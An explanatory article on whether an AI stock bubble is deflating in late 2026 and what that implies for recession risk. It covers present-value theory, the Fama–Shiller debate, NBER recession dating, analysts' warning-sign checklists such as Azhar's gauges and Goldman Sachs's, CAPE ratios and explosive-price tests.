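# Signs that an AI stock bubble is deflating, and what they say about recession risk

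## What a deflating bubble is, and what a recession is

An AI stock bubble is a period in which the shares of companies that depend heavily on artificial intelligence trade well above what their likely future earnings justify. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, those shares have risen far faster than the rest of the market, and the companies have spent heavily on data centres. In autumn 2026 the shares fell sharply. Economists disagree about whether the earlier prices were a bubble and whether a long fall could cause a recession.

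### Who pays whom in the AI economy

Chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom supply the processors on which AI models run. Their biggest customers are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the very large cloud companies known as hyperscalers. These companies fill data centres with chips, use some of the computing power themselves and rent out much of the rest. Neoclouds, of which CoreWeave is the best known, also rent out AI chips, but they are smaller and borrow heavily to buy them. AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power to build and run their models, then sell access to businesses and the public. Goldman Sachs projected in August 2026 that worldwide capital spending on AI would pass $1 trillion that year.

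In the simplest case, money flows from the user of a model to the laboratory, then to the cloud company and the chipmaker. It also flows the other way, because suppliers invest in their customers. Shiller and Black (2026) describe an example in *Quarterly Review and Outlook Using the CAPE Ratio*. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips. CoreWeave's largest client is Microsoft, and OpenAI is both a major investor in CoreWeave and a financial partner of Nvidia and Microsoft. Analysts cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Should we fear an artificial intelligence bubble bust?* call this pattern circular financing. Vendor financing is an older term for a supplier lending to its customers or investing in them.

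Suppose a chipmaker invests $1 billion in an AI lab, the lab spends it all at a neocloud, and the neocloud spends $700 million of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $700 million in sales, though no outside customer has paid yet. The investment was sensible if outside customers come later, but if they don't, the chipmaker loses both its stake and its sales.

In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), finance experts disagree about the danger of suppliers financing their customers. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thinks the feedback between suppliers and customers makes the industry more fragile. Campbell Harvey of Duke was reminded of Lucent and Nortel, telecom-equipment makers that financed their customers in 1999, but pointed out that Nvidia's financing is small relative to its cash flows. Jonathan Parker of MIT sees an advantage in chip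 suppliers carrying the risk instead of banks and pension funds.

Duffie and Parker could both be right, because circular money could make AI shares fall faster and still leave the rest of the economy less exposed. But Parker's argument weakens as the hyperscalers borrow from outsiders. By June 2026, companies that had been buying back their own shares six months earlier were taking on debt.

### What a share is worth

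The standard starting point is present value. A dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, so an investor discounts each future payment at a yearly rate r. In the simplest model, which Robert Shiller of Yale set out in his Nobel lecture, Shiller (2014), in *Speculative Asset Prices*, the price P of a share equals the discounted sum of the dividends D that investors expect:

P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

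Economists call the right-hand side the fundamental value. If dividends grow forever at a steady rate g, the sum simplifies to D₁/(r − g), which depends heavily on the guess about g. In 2013, Shiller calculated this value for the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. With a discount rate of 7.6 percent and dividends growing at 5.1 percent a year, their pace over the previous decade, the index was worth 1,292. With growth of 2.5 percent, the average over thirty years, it was worth 669. The actual index moved between 1,494 and 1,802 that year. If reasonable estimates can differ by a factor of two for 500 established companies, the range must be wider for AI companies, whose hoped-for profits lie mostly in the future.

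A bubble is the part of the price that fundamental value does not explain. Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, writes this as P = F + B, where P is the price, F is fundamental value and B is the bubble. Most of the disagreement about bubbles arises because F, unlike P, cannot be looked up.

### Fama against Shiller

Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Shiller and Lars Peter Hansen. He built the theory of efficient markets, which holds that prices already reflect the available information. Fama said of the word "bubble" that it "drives me nuts", a remark that Guo (2026) replayed in *Are we in an AI bubble?* for listeners worried about AI.

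Shiller's case rests on a comparison he first published in 1981. For each year since 1871, he discounted the dividends that American companies later paid to calculate what a perfectly informed investor would have paid for their shares. That price climbs almost steadily, while actual share prices swing widely around it. Even after 1932, the bottom of the Depression, dividends did not stay low enough for long enough to justify the collapse in prices. Shiller compares the market to a weather forecaster whose predictions vary widely while the temperature barely changes. He attributes the swings to a social epidemic in which rising prices lead people to spread stories that justify the rise, and envy draws in more buyers.

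Fama answers that Shiller held r constant. Investors fear risk more in bad times and demand a higher return, and a higher r lowers the price even if dividends don't change. The finance economist John Cochrane goes further in a blog post (Cochrane 2013), arguing that finding "excess" volatility is mathematically the same as finding that expected returns vary over time. Shiller accepts an equivalence of this kind between the hypotheses but maintains that his tests are better at detecting mispricing. Both camps accept that news about dividends explains only a small part of the market's swings. They disagree about whether the rest is a sensible response to risk or a change in investors' mood, and price data alone have not settled the question.

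Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". His other, more practical objection is that he finds no reliable evidence that anyone can predict the decline. In December 1996 Shiller drew attention to high share prices, but the market then doubled before it fell.

Engsted shows that this objection does not apply to one kind of bubble. Investors may knowingly hold an overpriced share because they expect to sell it for more. If they require 8 percent a year and see a 10 percent chance each year that the bubble bursts completely, the bubble has to grow by 20 percent each year it survives (1.08 divided by 0.9). The average return is then 8 percent a year, so no test for predictable declines would detect the bubble, even though the shares are overpriced.

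In a few cases, the fundamental value is known and can be compared directly with the price. In a 2016 conversation with Fama, published by Chicago Booth Review, the behavioural economist Richard Thaler described an investment fund with the ticker symbol CUBA and no Cuban assets. For years its shares cost 10 to 15 percent less than its holdings were worth. When President Obama announced warmer relations with Cuba, they jumped to a premium of about 70 percent. Fama conceded the example but called it an anecdote. It proves that a story can move a price away from fundamental value, but not that this has happened to Nvidia's stock.

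Some investors therefore settle for a rule they can calculate. In *Valuing AI*, Grantham (2026) defines a bubble as an inflation-adjusted price two standard deviations above its long-term trend, a gap about twice the size of the usual swings. The rule is clear but sometimes wrong. Among more than 300 such cases, his firm found a few in which the world really had changed, including oil after 1970. In early 2026, Shiller and Laurence Black saw "some characteristics of a speculative bubble" in AI, but also signs of discipline, since investors had marked down Oracle and Broadcom after disappointing forecasts.

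### Corrections, slow deflation and crashes

Market commentators call a fall of at least 10 percent from a recent high a correction, and a fall of at least 20 percent a bear market. On 20 November 2026, the S&P 500 closed in a correction and the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 briefly touched a bear market, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). These labels describe only the size of a fall, not its cause, and a correction can reverse within weeks.

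There is less agreement on what counts as a crash. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) uses a drawdown of 40 percent, measured from peak to low, within two years. Bubbles can also end gradually. Shiller thinks the soap-bubble metaphor is misleading here, and notes that the booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 all reflated before long. An overpriced share can also return to its fundamental value without falling, if its price stays flat for years while earnings catch up.

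A definition of a deflating AI bubble should cover the slow case as well as the sudden one, and should leave out falls that hit all shares alike. One way is to divide an index of AI stocks by an index of all other shares. The bubble is deflating if that ratio has stood at least 20 percent below its peak for six months. Three cases show how the rule works:

| AI stocks | All other shares | Change in the ratio | Deflating, if it lasts six months? |
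|---|---|---|---|
| Down 30% | Down 10% | Down 22% | Yes |
| Unchanged | Up 25% | Down 20% | Yes |
| Down 30% | Down 30% | None | No |

The comparison index has to exclude AI companies because the hyperscalers now dominate the usual indexes. The thresholds are conventions, and a stricter analyst could choose others. In early December 2026, the autumn sell-off had not yet lasted long enough to count under this rule, even though AI shares had clearly done worse than the rest. The rule also assumes there was a bubble, but a lasting relative fall could just as well be a fair response to bad news about profits.

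### What a recession is, and how late its date arrives

In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit organisation, sets the accepted dates of recessions. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that the committee looks for a decline in economic activity that is deep, widespread and longer than a few months, though an extreme reading on one criterion can make up for a weaker one on another. The 2020 recession lasted only two months but qualified because it was so deep and widespread. A slump confined to one industry, such as data-centre construction, would not qualify, however severe.

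The committee follows six monthly measures: personal income excluding government transfers, two counts of employment, consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. Share prices are not among them. In recent decades the committee has given the most weight to income and payroll employment.

Newspapers often use a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP). The committee rejects this rule, partly because GDP can fall by trivial amounts for two quarters, and partly because the rule misses some recessions. The 2001 recession, which followed the dot-com bust, did not contain two consecutive quarters of decline. Growth can also stay positive but be so slow that unemployment rises. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* calls this a "growth recession", which, despite its name, is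 not a recession. An AI bust could therefore put many people out of work without the NBER declaring a recession.

The committee announces the dates of recessions late because it waits until it is unlikely to have to revise them. Since 1980, it has taken 4 to 12 months to announce a peak, after which a recession begins, and 8 to 21 months to announce a trough, when the recession ends, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*. The recessions that began in 1990 and 2020 were over before the committee declared them, and the 2001 recession was in its final month. As of August 2026, the latest peak on the list was still February 2020. If activity peaked in November 2026, the committee, at its past pace, would announce the peak between March and November 2027.

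### Hits, false alarms and lead time

People who want to know sooner have to rely on signals. A signal is a hit if the event it is supposed to predict follows, and a false alarm if it does not. The share of hits means little until compared with the base rate, which is how often the event happens overall. Lead time also matters, because a warning is hard to act on if it comes years early and useless if it comes after the event.

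Greenwood and colleagues searched American records since 1928 for industries whose shares had more than doubled in two years and had beaten the market by more than 100 percentage points. They found 40, of which 21 (53 percent) crashed within the next two years. The crash rate was 20 percent after run-ups of 50 percent relative to the market, and 80 percent after run-ups of 150 percent. A steep rise therefore helps predict a crash, which counts against the strongest reading of Fama.

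But investors who sold on the false alarms would have missed large gains. Health-care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained over 65 percent a year for three more years. Even when a crash did come, prices peaked on average six months after the signal, at 30 percent above their level at the signal. Fama can therefore be right that average returns after a run-up are ordinary, even though the risk of a crash is well above normal. The sample is also effectively smaller than 40 cases, since four of them were parts of the same dot-com boom.

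In WABE's *What's A Bubble?*, Fama doubts that people judge predictions honestly. He complains that the media celebrate whoever called the last bust without asking whether it was luck, and says that ten correct calls in a row would convince him. Shiller thinks he could make ten if he lived long enough. Recession signals are also hard to test because there are few cases. The United States has had six recessions since 1980, so an indicator with a perfect record over that time has been right only six times.

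### Two separate questions

An AI bubble deflates when prices and funding fall for one group of companies, while a recession is a decline in incomes, jobs and output across the economy. In October 1987 American shares lost more than 25 percent between a Thursday's close and the following Monday's, and people talked of a coming recession, but none came. When a fall in share prices and a recession do come together, the fall may not have caused the recession. Fama emphasises that share prices forecast real economic activity, so investors may be selling because they already expect a recession.

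The news of 4 December 2026 illustrates the difference between a deflating bubble and a recession. Technology shares fell by more than 3.8 percent that day, while most others held up better. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), the monthly jobs report showed that payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November and unemployment fell to 4 percent, though an economist at ING attributed the lower unemployment mainly to people leaving the workforce. These figures show a weak labour market, but one month of weakness is not a recession.

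A fall in AI shares can cause a recession only if it affects people and companies outside the industry. Fortune (2026) reported Shiller's argument that the crash of 1929 could not have caused the Great Depression by itself, because only about 2 percent of American households owned shares. He thinks fear did more of the damage. Today a large part of the population owns shares, directly or through retirement accounts, so a fall of the same size would affect far more household budgets.

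## The lists of warning signs analysts have proposed

Large technology booms are rare, so analysts who want to judge the AI boom before it ends have mostly turned to checklists. Each list gives the features one expert thinks past booms shared before they went wrong. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of AI companies, counts 58 warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international bodies and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, up from fewer than ten in the previous decade.

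### Azhar's five gauges

Azeem Azhar, an analyst who also invests in AI companies, published one of the most detailed lists in September 2025 through his research firm, Exponential View (2025). It has five gauges, each of which can be green, amber or red.

| Gauge | What it measures | Thresholds Azhar has given | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic strain | AI investment as a share of US GDP | Green up to 1%, amber up to 2%, red above | 0.9%, green |
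| Industry strain | AI investment divided by AI revenue | About 3 is healthy; no exact red line in the essay | About 6, amber |
| Revenue momentum | Years for AI revenue to double | No exact line in the essay | About 1, green |
| Valuation heat | Share prices divided by yearly earnings | 50 to 60 would look "frothy" | 32, green |
| Funding quality | How patient the money is, and how much is debt | Trouble if companies' own cash covers under 25% of investment | "Greenish" |

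Economic strain measures how heavily a country depends on one technology. American railway investment peaked at about 4 percent of GDP in 1872, just before a crash, while telecom investment peaked near 1 percent in the late 1990s. Azhar estimated that about 70 percent of the world's $370 billion of data-centre spending in 2025 would go to the United States, equal to 0.9 percent of US GDP. He warned that this figure understates the burden because an AI chip is good enough to train the best models for perhaps three years, while railway track lasts for decades.

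Industry strain is the ratio of investment to revenue from customers. For AI in 2025 it was roughly 6, based on revenue of about $60 billion, compared with about 2 for railways in 1872 and just under 4 for telecoms. Azhar still kept the gauge at amber, partly because customers were eager for computing power. Revenue momentum was his main reason for optimism. Revenue growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Railway revenue grew by 22 percent a year before its crash, doubling every 3.5 years, and telecom revenue grew by 16 percent, doubling every 4.7 years.

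Azhar measured valuation heat by the Nasdaq's price/earnings ratio, which was less than half its dot-com peak of about 72. He assessed funding quality by his own judgement. Microsoft and its peers could pay for most of their data centres out of profits, but he worried about weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave.

In September, Azhar wrote that two reds already meant a bubble. By November he had relaxed the rule so that two reds meant caution and three or more meant a bubble, as Nolan (2025) reported in *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs*. Azhar also defines a bubble strictly, requiring share values to fall by half and stay down for at least five years, and he would expect investment to halve as well. By that standard, nobody could confirm before 2031 that the autumn 2026 sell-off had ended a bubble.

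### How the readings have changed

The industry strain gauge turned red in November 2025. Nolan noted that this was partly because Azhar's team had switched from forecasts for 2025 to actual figures for the previous 12 months. The gauges for valuation heat and funding quality had moved to cautious, and the other two were green but getting worse.

By early 2026, no gauge was still red and two were amber. Azhar (2026) reported in *Why $650 billion in AI investment is not a bubble* that the ratio of investment to revenue had dropped from 6.1 to 4.7 in five months, which means that revenue had grown about 30 percent more than investment. One of the amber gauges was economic strain, at 1.6 percent of GDP according to *Everyone is looking for an AI bubble. The data says stampede*, another of his essays from that time.

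In *Everyone’s looking for a bubble. No one sees the stampede*, Azhar also summarised the sceptics' case that investment was outpacing revenue, that cheaper models might need fewer data centres, and that most companies used AI only as a chatbot. He replied that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can use 10 to 40 times as much computing as a simple chat. He therefore expected a shortage of data centres and predicted that industry strain would fall below 3 by the second quarter of 2026.

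That prediction almost certainly failed on actual 12-month figures. In June, Azhar's firm put the past year's AI revenue outside China at about $110 billion, according to 李's Chinese-language report *AI季度收入首超折旧成本，万亿美元算力豪赌步入回报验证期？*. A ratio below 3 would have required investment of less than $330 billion, below even the $370 billion he had expected for 2025. Annualising the latest figures gives revenue of about $175 billion, which lowers the ratio.

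The June study also introduced a less demanding test, which compares revenue with depreciation, the yearly loss in value of chips and buildings. It found that revenue first exceeded depreciation in the first quarter of 2026. This test is easier to pass while investment is growing, because $100 billion of equipment that lasts five years adds only $20 billion a year to depreciation.

In the latest update, on 30 November 2026, Warren and Gildea (2026) estimated in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Revenue has to grow by 64 percent a year, or about 2.7-fold in total, to cover the cost of those that companies have committed to for the next two years. Chip buyers could still cut undelivered orders.

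Other readings had worsened during the year. In *Talking With Azeem Azhar* (Krugman, 2026), a June conversation with the economist Paul Krugman, Azhar said that funding quality was worse than nine months earlier. He saw no danger to the whole financial system because, unlike in 2008, investors could tell which companies were in trouble. In October, Azhar (2026) found in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that Anthropic's growth was very high but slowing. The company's filing for its stock-market listing did not show whether it could grow fast enough to pay for the computing power it had promised to buy.

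### Six indicators without thresholds

The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, published a broader list in November 2025. *Is there an AI bubble?* recommends watching AI investment, data-centre construction times, adoption, the prices of AI products, competition between AI companies, and public trust. Its argument is that today's share prices depend on future revenue, which each of these factors could reduce. For example, distrust slows adoption, and competition pushes down prices. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says that donations do not influence its findings.

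The list has no thresholds, so two people could look at the same facts and disagree about whether a warning had appeared. For example, Brookings treats construction delays as a threat to revenue, while Azhar treats them as evidence that demand exceeds supply. Both could be right, since a company with eager customers still loses sales if it cannot get electricity.

The price indicator has a similar problem, because falling prices reduce revenue only if demand doesn't rise enough to compensate. 李 reports that Google, OpenAI and others have found that a 10 percent price cut typically raises usage by 12 to 18 percent. That increases revenue by 1 to 6 percent, so a fall in prices could be mildly good news.

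### Goldman Sachs and the late 1990s

In June 2026, Goldman Sachs compared the AI boom with just one earlier boom, that of the late 1990s. *高盛再谈AI热潮现状*, 赵's Chinese account of the bank's research note, lists four features of that period: unusually high investment, falling profit margins across the economy, fast-growing corporate borrowing, and a widening current-account deficit (roughly, a country's shortfall in trade and income from abroad). Goldman found only the first clearly present, with technology investment above its 1990s peak as a share of GDP. But profits were still near their highs, the current-account deficit was narrowing, and the finances of companies as a whole had held up, even though the hyperscalers had much less cash left over.

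The missing signs are only partly reassuring. In the late 1990s the rest of the American economy was booming, with real disposable income growing 5 to 6 percent a year. Over the two years before Goldman's note, real disposable income grew about 1 percent a year. Slower income growth makes the economy less likely to overheat, but it also means there would be less growth elsewhere to offset a fall in AI spending.

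Goldman also tried to compare share prices with fundamental value. AI companies had gained about $27 trillion in market value since November 2022. The bank's baseline estimate was that AI would bring American owners of capital extra income with a present value of $9 trillion. Counting only the companies most dependent on AI reduced the gain to $14 trillion, still well above the baseline. Closing the gap requires several favourable assumptions at once, such as faster adoption and American companies taking half of the world's AI revenue.

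Share prices still looked reasonable relative to forecast earnings, but those earnings came partly from the investment boom itself. If a chipmaker's shares cost $100 and it earns $5 a share, its price/earnings ratio is 20. If its customers then stop expanding and its earnings halve, the ratio at the same share price rises to 40. Goldman therefore thought the main risk had moved from a "valuation bubble" to an "earnings bubble". This is a serious problem for Azhar's valuation gauge, which can stay green because the boom is inflating profits.

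Bobby Molavi, a senior trader at Goldman, offered a shorter list in October 2026. As 李, in *高盛：AI资本开支周期逼近拐点，美股三大风险信号已亮两盏*, reported, his three signals are:

- share prices moving away from actual earnings
- lenders demanding more from AI borrowers
- growth in capital spending slowing down

Molavi judged that the first two signs had appeared. To show how forecasts can mislead, he noted that in March 2000 the S&P 500 traded at 25 times forecast earnings but 39 times the earnings companies actually achieved. Goldman's June note described credit spreads as tight, but by October they had begun to widen.

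His remaining signal had yet to appear, but Goldman expected growth in the hyperscalers' capital spending to peak at 116 percent a year in the third quarter of 2026 and fall to just over 20 percent by the end of 2027. Spending would still rise at that rate, but by smaller amounts. If a company raises its spending from $100 to $216, and then by 20 percent to $259, the yearly increase drops from $116 to $43. That would disappoint investors who bought suppliers' shares expecting ever larger increases.

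The S&P 500 closed in a correction about a month after Molavi's note. That counts in his favour, but it is only one case, and he had not claimed that AI investment had already peaked.

### Where the lists agree

| Sign | Azhar | Brookings | Goldman Sachs | Molavi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size or growth of AI investment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debt and outside funding | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
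| Share prices compared with earnings | Yes | No | Yes, alongside its four signs | Yes |
| AI revenue or customer demand | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Construction delays, competition, trust | No | Yes | No | No |
| Profits and trade in the wider economy | No | No | Yes | No |

Every list includes investment, and all but Brookings's include funding. Krugman's guest saw no bubble but thought financing needed watching, and the Swiss asset manager Vontobel reached a similar view in *Reality check for artificial intelligence* in the summer of 2026. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these analysts look at the same companies and remember the same telecom crash. For judging recession risk, the bigger problem is that only Goldman's list covers the economy outside AI.

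### Thresholds from a handful of booms

Azhar's September essay describes the railway, telecom and dot-com busts in enough detail to set thresholds. But with five gauges and adjustable cut-offs for each, it is easy to find a rule that fits three cases, so the fit is weak evidence that the rule would work on a fourth.

The rule does not fit even those three well. According to the essay, two gauges were red before the telecom crash (revenue growth and funding quality) and two before the dot-com crash (industry strain and valuations). The later three-red rule would have rated both only a "caution". In early 2026, however, Azhar wrote that at least three gauges were red before the railway and telecom crashes. He may have rescored the past cases, but readers who rely on the dashboard would want to know how.

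Another weakness is that the dashboard's false alarm rate is hard to estimate. That would require data on booms that ended well, and Azhar has discussed few of these. He cited one on the Latitude Media podcast *How do we know if we're in an AI bubble?*: electricity in the early twentieth century, which took up 1 percent of American GDP at one point and paid off because demand grew with supply. Greenwood and colleagues, by contrast, could count both crashes and false alarms among 40 run-ups in share prices. The investment research firm BCA Research (2025) doubts that going further back in time solves the problem, since distant bubbles differ from today's in important ways. It limits its own framework to about a century of American shares.

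Azhar's firm has since collected many more cases. Warren and Gildea report that Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed large physical construction. Three in four of these booms ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. AI resembles the past busts in that investors can buy shares in companies devoted purely to it, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for construction. But unlike in those busts, customer demand has so far kept up with what companies have built.

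This answers the complaint about sample size, but it also means that optimism requires stronger evidence. If three in four such booms end badly, the odds of a bust start at 3 to 1. Even if a dashboard with no reds were four times as common before booms that last as before busts, seeing one would only lower the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43 percent chance of a bust.

### Several red lights from one piece of bad news

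Counting the red gauges works best if they are independent. If each of the five were red 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, three or more would be red together less than 1 percent of the time, so three reds would be striking. If the gauges always moved together, three or more would be red 10 percent of the time.

Azhar's gauges overlap a good deal. Industry strain and revenue momentum both depend on AI revenue, while investment affects economic strain, industry strain and the share of spending that companies can cover with their own cash. If customers stopped spending more on AI, momentum would weaken and industry strain would rise. Lenders would probably become nervous too, which would lower funding quality. The dashboard could then show three red gauges because of a single problem. That problem might be serious enough to justify the alarm, but counting the gauges as three separate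 warnings would overstate the evidence.

### Definitions that change the colour

The industry strain rating went from amber to red in November 2025, even though the AI industry's finances had not suddenly deteriorated. The reported ratio was about 6 both before and after the change.

The later improvement also depends on how Azhar's team counts revenue. In early 2026 he put AI revenue for December 2025 at $13.8 billion, or about $166 billion a year. In June he told Krugman that the annualised figure at the end of May was $150 billion, after his team had spent months removing double counting. Revenue grew rapidly between those dates, so the two figures must be based on different definitions. The newer figure is probably better, but it casts doubt on the earlier fall in the ratio to 4.7.

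The gauge for economic strain has the same difficulty. According to Huxiu, the capital spending of four large technology companies has reached 2.44 percent of American GDP, which is above Azhar's threshold for red. But some of that money goes abroad. Azhar assumed that 70 percent of data centre spending would stay in the United States in 2025. If the same share applies here, the figure is 1.7 percent and the gauge is amber.

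Differences in how companies define revenue can also affect share prices. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported on 8 October 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, when a figure of about $70 billion had been circulating. Investors had scaled up OpenAI's number to compare it with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners and OpenAI does not. CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent that day and Oracle's fell 6 percent, although the timing alone does not prove that the report was the cause.

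### Signs of a bubble that is already shrinking

Most checklists are designed to detect a bubble that is still growing, and some of their signs improve when it bursts. Suppose AI companies cut yearly investment from $600 billion to $300 billion while revenue stalls at $120 billion. Industry strain, the ratio of investment to revenue, would fall from 5 to 2.5, which is better than the level Azhar considers healthy. Economic strain would halve, and valuation heat would fall if share prices fell faster than earnings. Only revenue momentum and funding quality would clearly get worse, so the dashboard could show more green during the bust than before it.

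Azhar's original essay partly deals with this by naming signs of a turn that are separate from the five gauges. They include a hyperscaler cutting its investment by more than a fifth, a lasting fall in customer spending, and a shrinking backlog of Nvidia orders.

Both tight and widening credit spreads can be warning signs. Barry Ritholtz's *RealTime Bubble Checklist* (2025) noted that spreads were very tight, a sign that lenders were charging little for risk, though he concluded that the market looked more like a late-stage boom than a bubble. A year later, Molavi was worried because spreads were widening. *Where the Wild Things Are* (2016), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, explains that measures of investors' fear tend to react late because investors don't knowingly underprice risk and become afraid only after discovering their mistake. Such measures are therefore poor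 tools for preventing a bubble, but they are quite useful for noticing that one has begun to deflate.

A peak in public attention may be another sign. *How to spot a bubble bursting* found that Google searches for bitcoin, GameStop and several other popular investments peaked at almost the same time as their prices. But it also reported that searches often spike without prices falling later, and that AI stocks kept rising for weeks after searches for them peaked.

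The investment writer Luke Lango designed his list specifically to track a decline. Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Has a Warning System. Here's What It's Saying Now*, published in October 2026, describes 13 signals in three stages. "Froth" covers debt, vendor financing and record share sales. "Cracks" include good news no longer lifting share prices, and money becoming harder to raise. "Confirmation" covers cancelled projects, cuts in chip orders and empty data centres. Lango wrote down in advance which event would trigger each signal, so he can't easily explain away bad news.

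Seven signals were active in late October, all in the "froth" and "cracks" stages. Investors who wait for confirmation will probably sell too late, because share prices usually peak before capital spending does. The later signs matter more for recession risk, because cancelling projects and chip orders directly reduces output and jobs.

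## Share prices and statistical tests for bubbles

Share prices usually react to bad news before investment, jobs or output do, and American share price records go back to 1871. Some analysts compare prices with profits, while others study the pattern of prices alone. Neither group can observe fundamental value, so both can mistake a justified rise for a bubble.

### Prices compared with ten years of profits

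Shiller and the economist John Campbell developed the cyclically adjusted price/earnings ratio, or CAPE, in the 1980s. It divides a price by average yearly earnings over the previous ten years, after adjusting for inflation. The long average smooths out booms and slumps in profits.

Suppose a chipmaker's shares cost $240. In today's dollars, it earned $4 a share in each of eight years, then $9, then $19 in the latest year. Analysts expect $24 next year.

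| Earnings used | Earnings per share | Price/earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's forecast (the forward ratio) | $24 | 10 |
| Latest year | $19 | 12.6 |
| Ten-year average (CAPE) | $6 | 40 |

The shares look cheap on the forward ratio, but they are a bargain only if the profits last. Goldman Sachs described the risk that they won't as an "earnings bubble". Shares tend to look cheapest on forward ratios near a cyclical peak because forecasters assume the boom will last another year.

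CAPE has the opposite problem when profits have risen permanently, because it makes shares look more expensive than they are. If the world now needs far more chips every year, the eight years at $4 are a poor guide to future profits. The ratio therefore works better for an index of 500 companies than for a single fast-growing company, and it can't be used to value AI laboratories, which don't have ten years of profits.

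The S&P 500's cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) peaked at about 44 in December 1999 and was near 40 in late 2025. A high CAPE is a poor guide to when prices will fall. The ratio passed its 1929 peak of about 33 in 1997, and the index then rose by more than half before it began to fall in March 2000.

Interest rates also affect how high a ratio is reasonable. A CAPE of 40 means average earnings are 2.5 percent of the price. On 4 December 2026 a ten-year US government bond yielded about 5 percent, and consumers expected inflation of 3.5 percent over the next year, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). If inflation stayed at that rate, the bond would return about 1.5 percent a year after inflation. Shares at a CAPE of 40 would then return only about one percentage point more than the much safer bond, unless earnings grew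 well beyond their ten-year average.

### What separates the run-ups that crash

Greenwood and colleagues also looked for features visible to investors at the time that might have distinguished the 21 run-ups in their sample that crashed from the 19 that did not. Volatility, trading volume, share issuance and the path of prices all helped. The run-ups that crashed tended to be more volatile, with accelerating prices and more new shares sold by companies in those industries.

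Two industries can have the same total gain but different acceleration. An industry that gains 41 percent a year for two years doubles, and so does one that gains 10 percent in the first year and 82 percent in the next. The study's results suggest that the industry with accelerating gains is more likely to crash.

With only 40 cases, some of these features could be flukes. If researchers test ten unrelated features, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 percent test by luck. Greenwood and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating the analysis on industries in other countries, where run-ups also raised the risk of a crash.

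Whether AI shares pass the study's threshold depends on how an analyst weights them. ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026) reported that by mid-September 2026, Nvidia had gained 18 percent for the year and AMD 155 percent. An equal mix of the two would have gained about 87 percent. If Nvidia were ten times AMD's size, a mix weighted by size would have gained only about 30 percent. The study weighted companies by size, so a large gain in a much smaller company's shares has little effect on the result.

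Share issuance has clearly picked up. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and in October SpaceX was seeking to raise about $40 billion, much of it to buy Nvidia chips.

### The test for explosive prices

Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu proposed the best-known statistical test for bubbles in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* (2015). The test checks whether a series, often the ratio of price to dividends, is growing in proportion to its own size, as the bubble in Engsted's example has to. In simplified form, the model is:

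y(t) = μ + δ · y(t − 1) + e(t)

Here y(t) is this month's ratio, y(t − 1) is last month's, μ is a constant and e(t) is a random shock. The ratio moves randomly with no tendency to speed up if δ equals 1, and is explosive if δ is above 1. With μ at zero and δ at 1.02, the model predicts that a ratio of 50 will rise by 1 next month and a ratio of 100 by 2.

One test on the whole record can miss a bubble that has already burst, because a climb followed by a collapse looks like a series returning to its average. Phillips and his colleagues therefore use many overlapping periods:

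1. Choose a month to examine and a minimum length of data. Their formula gives 40 months for a record of 400 months.
2. Estimate δ over every period that ends in the chosen month and is at least that long.
3. For each period, subtract 1 from the estimate of δ and divide by its standard error. An estimate of 1.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a score of 2.
4. Keep the highest score and compare it with a critical value, which comes from running the same procedure on simulated series that contain no bubble.
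5. Repeat for every month. The episode starts when the score first rises above the critical value and ends when it falls back below, provided that it has lasted long enough not to be a blip.

Applied to the S&P 500, the method dated one episode from November 1928 to October 1929, which closely fits the 1929 crash. It dated the dot-com boom from November 1995 to August 2001. That start was more than four years before the market's peak, and the end was five months after the peak in economic activity, which the NBER dates to March 2001. The method can date a sudden crash well, but in a slow deflation it may not detect the end until after a recession has begun.

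It also identified an episode in early 2009, when share prices were collapsing, because a fall can be explosive too. An explosive price is not necessarily a bubble. Dividing the price by dividends removes some of the effect of growing profits, but investors may reasonably pay more today for profits they expect later.

Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) applied the test to AI shares in *Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom*. They studied the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla) from January 2017 to January 2025, and allowed for movements in the wider market and industry when testing individual companies. For the period from December 2022, they found bubbles in the Nasdaq and in all seven companies except Apple.

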